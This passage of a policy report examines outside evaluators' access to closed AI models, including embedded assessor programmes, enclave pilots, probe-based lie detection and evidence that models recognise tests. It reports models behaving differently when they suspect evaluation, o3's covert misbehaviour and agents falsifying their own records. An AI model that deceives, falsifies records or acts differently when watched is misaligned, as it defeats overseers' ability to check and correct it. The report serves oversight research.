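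Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about details of its architecture leaking because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing.

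Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covered. These terms are better for the evaluator than OpenAI's in August, which let the company remove anything non-public. They took some negotiation. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

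OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The OpenAI entries in the table below rely partly on the company's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and partly on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

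| Evaluator and developer | Task | Terms on record |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Employee-like access; publishes without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions |
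| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then test its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run; can query saved versions of the model |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's internal alignment tests | On site for six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

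METR's planned work at OpenAI would fill one gap from August by letting METR question versions of the model it is studying. Goodfire's role is also unusual because it lets an outside company look at the internals of a closed model. But the main readers of Goodfire's work are OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees are authorised to talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone else approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI can also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

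Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this an attestation, but unlike the report from a secure enclave, it is only a statement by the company. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If Apollo finds this in the logs, it can publish it. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot repeat what the engineer said. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it could also keep out a true account of a failure that left no records, if OpenAI won't confirm it.

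Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the narrow scopes and noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that talking with staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He is right on the published terms, at least for this first phase.

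The placements have produced few results so far. SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and METR has reviewed several of these reports over the past year, but that work began before the October arrangement. Apollo has not given a start date, but its four-month assessment would run until mid-March 2027 even if it began on the day of the announcement. Transluce's six-week assessment would end in late December at the earliest. As of late November, the OpenAI assessors had published their terms and plans but apparently no findings.

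## What the arrangements permitted and blocked, compared

Even the evaluators inside Anthropic cannot see the architecture of its models. The other arrangements also limited what people could access, but the limits differed. The column on attacks in the table below covers deliberate attempts to defeat the controls.

| Arrangement | Protected, and from whom | Main controls | What left | Real secrets? | Attack on the controls? | Deepest access |
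|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Dailymotion, 2022–23 | Users' records, from researchers | Mock data, code review, noise at LinkedIn | Approved statistics | Yes | None reported | Statistics on logged data |
| EleutherAI, 2024 | Training data, from the evaluator | Mock data, code review, staff check of results | A summary | One dataset of three | None reported | Keyword search |
| GPT-2 enclave, 2024 | Model and questions, from each other's owners and the cloud operator | Enclave, joint approval of code | Output of the agreed code | No | None reported | Full architecture |
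| Gemini enclave, 2026 | Weights, from evaluators; prompts, from Google | Enclave, joint approval, partial limits on code | Replies, to the evaluator | Yes | None reported | Inputs and outputs |
| NDIF | Host's computers and other users, from users | Keys, module whitelist, containers | Whatever the user saves | No | None reported | Activations, gradients, parameters, small adapters |
| GLM-5.1 enclave, 2026 | Weights, from the evaluator | Enclave, short list of operations, egress rules | By design, limited results | No | None reported | Activations and steering |
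| UK AISI and CAISI, since 2024 | Weights and safeguards, from testers and thieves | Agreements, vetting, access through an endpoint | Replies and findings | Yes | None reported | Models without safeguards, classifier scores, some written reasoning |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | Trade secrets, from the public and competitors | On-site work, data on request, redaction | A redacted report | Yes | None reported, but the team tested whether its records were complete | Unedited transcripts |
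| Embedded evaluators, since October 2026 | Architecture, customer data and trade secrets, from evaluators and their other clients | Company computers, redaction, rules on interviews | Apparently no findings yet from OpenAI's assessors | Yes | None reported | Varies from document review to model internals |

### Text from closed models, internals from public ones

Outside researchers who studied closed models mostly received text, whether replies, written reasoning or transcripts. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model.

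Even then, developers sometimes made exceptions by letting outsiders fine-tune a closed model on their own data or see the probability the model gave each word. Anthropic also showed the institutes live scores from its classifiers. Charnock and colleagues class all of these as grey-box access. Goodfire's work on model internals at OpenAI, announced in November, is a larger exception, though it mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers.

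Independent researchers could read and change activations only in models that anyone could already download. This doesn't prove that developers would refuse such access to closed models, because people who build a new tool usually try it on public models before they ask a company for access to a closed one. The enclave tests are better evidence, because the same nonprofit moved from a public model to a private one. In 2024 the researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, but two years later, when the enclave held a private model, AVERI saw only the model's replies.

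It also seems that people's time was a bigger burden than computing, but the evidence is thin. The only published measurement comes from the GPT-2 rehearsal, which involved no secrets. Moving the assets and running the code took about 4 per cent of that session. Participants in the Gemini test named legal agreements and code review as the main burdens but did not publish how many hours they took. At OpenAI, the search for missing transcripts was one reason a single planned visit became three.

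In some cases, computing limited researchers more than human review did. NDIF has no one to approve experiments, so its users wait for the queue and for models to load. The GLM-5.1 demonstration also needed no developer's approval, but it measured a slowdown of up to about five times. The investigators at OpenAI could not have read their transcripts without a large allowance of free computing. Human review seems to be the main constraint when someone has a secret to protect and the analysis needs little computing.

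Nobody reports testing the controls by attacking them in any of the nine arrangements. The investigators' random check of messages at OpenAI tested whether the evidence was complete, not how well the controls protected the company's secrets.

### How far extra queries can replace internals

If a company will not open up its model, an auditor might compensate by asking more questions or using more computing power to analyse the answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured when this works. They simulated auditors with different levels of access to the model's internals, numbers of queries, and amounts of computing power, represented by the size of the auditor's own analysis model, or probe. They trained a probe for each combination and measured how well it did the audit. If two combinations gave the same quality, an auditor could trade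 one for the other.

Goyal and colleagues' first audit estimates a model's fairness gap. If a hiring model approves 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. The probe has to estimate it from 4 to 100 queries. To give the probes a wide range of gaps to learn from, they trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and pushed some towards larger gaps and others towards smaller ones.

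Access to all the hidden layers reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the outputs are visible without special access.

An auditor who splits her queries evenly between two groups and compares the averages has a standard error of at most 1/√n, where n is the total number of queries. That is 10 percentage points with 100 queries, 5 with 400 and 1 with 10,000. Researchers asked this kind of question about LinkedIn's job postings. For such audits, a company that allows plenty of queries withholds little of value by refusing to show a model's activations.

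The second audit checks whether the developer cheats by reporting the model's response to a different case from the one the auditor asked about. For example, if a lender's model rejected an applicant, the lender might send back the result for a similar applicant whom the model accepted. Goyal and colleagues built 1,500 more small classifiers and, for each dishonest answer, chose a nearby input that the model placed in the opposite class with about the same confidence.

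They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. Adding the model's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and still carries details of the case that the model actually processed.

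The average rose only to about 0.69, but it includes auditors with a single query per model, who did little better than guessing. The simulated developer was also fairly careless, since it handed over the true internals for the substituted case. A developer that forged the internals too would be harder to catch.

White-box access and enclaves are both ways to guard against a developer swapping one model answer for another. In an enclave, agreed code can pass each question to the model and return the reply, so the developer has no opportunity to make the swap. This reveals no activations, but it works only if the evaluator can check all the code, which AVERI could not do.

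### Detecting lies with and without activations

The third audit is closest to the concerns of safety evaluators. Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights: Mistral-Small-3.1, Gemma-3, Llama-3.3 and Qwen-2.5. The models labeled statements true or false, sometimes with an instruction to deceive. A probe then classified each reply as a lie or not, without access to the instruction.

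The table gives the AUROC of the largest probes, averaged over the four models from the results that Goyal and colleagues report for each one.

| What the probe sees | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one late hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five earlier layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

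Probes given one hidden layer and 100 conversations scored slightly better than probes given 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. Adding the remaining layers or using larger probes helped little, and logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, did about as well as the neural networks.

The difference between an AUROC of 0.90 and one of 0.98 would matter a great deal to a company that screens millions of conversations. If the scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor can tolerate one false alarm in 100 honest replies, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would catch about 30 per cent of lies. One with 0.98 would catch about 72 per cent.

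Results differed between models in ways the averages don't show. The probes for Mistral did better with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers than with 100 conversations and one layer, so more data could replace access to hidden layers. For Qwen, even the full set of conversations came nowhere near replacing that access. A regulator that based an access rule on tests of one model could therefore get it wrong for another.

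The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With all the hidden layers and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, a model under pressure from a user with harmful intentions chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, and the probes for Llama and Mistral detected these lies no better than guessing. Extra training data often made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned to recognise the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. White-box access made it much easier to detect the kinds of lie used in training, but did not provide a general lie detector.

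It is uncertain how far these results apply to the closed models in the pilots. The classifiers in the first two audits had 865 weights each, while some of the probes had 200,000. The language models were much more realistic, but Goyal and colleagues tested them on only one audit task. They also left out fine-tuning, access to weights, and human testers' main technique, asking questions that adapt to earlier answers. Such questions might catch lies that a probe reading a single reply would miss, so the results may understate what black-box auditors can do.

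The method also requires every level of access to the model. Outsiders can apply it to open models, but only the developer of a closed model can measure how much of one kind of access makes up for the lack of another. A developer that claims its evaluators can manage with more queries instead of activations could test this on its own model and publish the result.

### Models that recognise a test

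More queries are less useful if the model behaves differently whenever it suspects a test, because they then measure more precisely how it behaves when it suspects one. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post written with AVERI, bases its case for deeper access on this problem. Several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, have written in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation.

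Apollo Research supports this with an experiment it ran with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. So o3's suspicion that it was being tested seems to have changed its behaviour substantially.

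Reading a model's reasoning will not always reveal that it suspects a test. Anthropic found signs of test recognition in Mythos Preview's activations 6.5 per cent of the time, but the model wrote about it only 0.8 per cent of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to test recognition in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

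Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume every model may recognise a test. It asks for access to unfiltered reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer steers its model to make it less likely to recognise internal tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, a developer should give outside evaluators the kinds of access its own evaluators used, or show why outsiders don't need them.

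The o3 experiment is strong evidence for the problem but weaker evidence for the full remedy. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning, which ordinary customers cannot do but which does not require access to activations. A developer could offer an interface for editing reasoning with much less risk to its weights. Activations are needed to study suspicion that the model does not write down, and the figures on that come from Anthropic's own analysis. Outsiders cannot check those figures without similar access, which is a good reason for the rule that evaluators should get the access the developer's own staff had.

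The lie detection results also suggest some caution about probes that detect whether a model recognises a test. Researchers usually build these probes by contrasting prompts that look like tests with prompts that look like real use, so a probe trained on one style of test may miss another, as the lie detectors missed new kinds of lie. Steering depends less on a probe's output, because the evaluator can see whether the model's behaviour changes, but she still has to find the right direction to steer in.

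Apollo Research and AVERI would both benefit from the access they recommend, but their argument fits what UK AISI found when it tested GPT-6 Astra. The institute considered the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation.

### Proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels that developers and regulators could use to describe what evaluators receive. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

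Access Level 1 gives evaluators black-box access, including to the model's reasoning, versions saved during training and a version without safeguards. They also get basic information and at least 20 business days. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, control over how the model selects words, word probabilities, classifier responses and fuller information. Level 3 adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom training objective, full access to the classifiers, comprehensive information and more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" in the European Union's code of practice, though the code does not define its terms this way. They think developers could offer Level 2 now.

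Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, use the same three levels but put both unfiltered reasoning and the reading of selected activations at Level 2. Charnock and colleagues put unfiltered reasoning at Level 1 and leave activations until Level 3.

If, as Goyal and colleagues found, one late layer provides nearly all the benefit for detecting lies, a developer could offer that layer's activations and keep the rest closed. This would be a normal part of the middle level under one scheme and an experimental step beyond the state of the art under the other. A company could therefore cite the stricter scheme to justify refusing a fairly modest request.

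Hurel and colleagues also rate the security risks of each kind of access. They consider changing a model's internals the riskiest, mainly because someone could tamper with the model or remove its safeguards. They rate reading the internals as a high risk for theft and accidental exposure. But that rating covers the weights as well as the activations, so it probably overstates the risk of releasing a single layer, especially with a limit on outputs. They call the ratings indicative and open to revision.

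The pilots do not match the levels exactly. The Gemini test fell short of Level 1 because AVERI is not known to have received a version without safeguards or saved versions from training. The government institutes had most of Level 1's model access and some of Level 2's, including classifier scores. But testers sometimes had far less time than the levels call for. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while even Level 1 calls for about a month.

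METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI was uneven in a different way. The team could not query the main model, which is less access than Level 1 provides, but it read unedited internal transcripts, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for Level 3. EleutherAI's evaluator also had no model to test, but she could run approved searches on private training data. Charnock and colleagues count such controlled queries among the most comprehensive forms of disclosure.

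NDIF offers most of the model access that Level 3 includes, but it is a research service for public models and was not meant to supply confidential information about them. Pour Demain's interface for GLM-5.1 gives access to activations, which belong to Level 3, but not to fine-tuning, which belongs to Level 2. Among the embedded evaluators, METR's team at OpenAI can query saved versions of a model, a Level 1 feature, and Goodfire's access to internals resembles Level 3.

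A single number would hide most of these differences. Charnock and colleagues allow developers to give different levels of model access, information and time, so reporting the three separately would be more useful. Apollo Research's rule is also useful because it compares outside access with what the developer's own evaluators had for the same model.

### Building a lie detector for a closed model

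Suppose a researcher wants to train a lie detector on a closed model, using activations from a layer 6,144 numbers wide. The method of Goyal and colleagues would take her five steps.

1. She asks the model whether several hundred statements are true, sometimes with an instruction to deceive, and keeps the replies. A reply counts as a lie if the model had this instruction and gave a wrong answer that it otherwise gets right.
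2. She runs each conversation through the model again, records one late layer, and averages its activations over the reply.
3. She trains a classifier to separate the lies from the honest replies.
4. She tests it on new statements and on other kinds of lie.
5. She takes her results out of the protected environment.

Access is a bigger obstacle than computing, as the table shows. Goyal and colleagues needed only 2.4 GPU-hours to replay the main set of conversations through all four language models.

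| Arrangement | How far she would get | What would stop her |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Dailymotion and EleutherAI | Not to step 1 | The servers held data, with no model to question |
| GPT-2 enclave | Possibly all five steps, on GPT-2 | A closed model's owner would have to reveal its architecture and approve her code |
| Gemini enclave | Step 1 | AVERI's test returned only replies |
| NDIF | All five steps, on open models | It hosts no closed models |
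| GLM-5.1 enclave | All five steps, if she can train inside the enclave | No developer of a closed model has adopted the interface |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Step 1, with a model that refuses little | Published tests of closed models included no activations |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Part of step 1 | The team could not run the main model |
| METR's embedded team at OpenAI | Step 1, on saved versions of the model | The published terms promise queries, not activations |
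| Goodfire at OpenAI | Possibly all five steps | It serves mainly OpenAI's researchers and will publish only some findings |

A researcher who can get only a model's replies could still train a classifier on the text. In the experiments with open models, this gave an average AUROC of 0.86 with 3,000 conversations, but the result for a particular closed model could be much better or worse. She could not find out how much better her results would have been with the model layer she couldn't access.

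The investigators at OpenAI had unusually good material for such a detector. Their transcripts included agents that had falsified their own records without being told to, which is more realistic than a model that lies on request. But step 2 requires running the transcripts through the same model again, and OpenAI had deactivated it. If OpenAI ever let outsiders replay the transcripts in a protected environment, those outsiders could check whether a detector trained on simple lies also recognises such falsification.

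Pour Demain's interface comes closest to supporting the whole experiment on a closed model. The averaged activations for 3,000 conversations would take up about 37 megabytes, well over a one-megabyte output limit, so the researcher would have to train the classifier inside the enclave and export only a few scores.

To study the detector's mistakes, she would have to submit another program or persuade the developer to release a small sample of misclassified conversations.

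Step 4 is also difficult for one kind of lie that Goyal and colleagues tested, in which a model claims not to know the answer when a user states a harmful purpose. To label this a lie, the researcher has to establish that the model does know. For a dangerous question, the surest way may be to ask a version of the model without safeguards. UK AISI has received such versions of closed models but is not known to have had their activations. The GLM-5.1 interface provides activations but has so far run only on a public model. None of the published terms for independent evaluators of a closed model clearly offer both activations and a version without safeguards.
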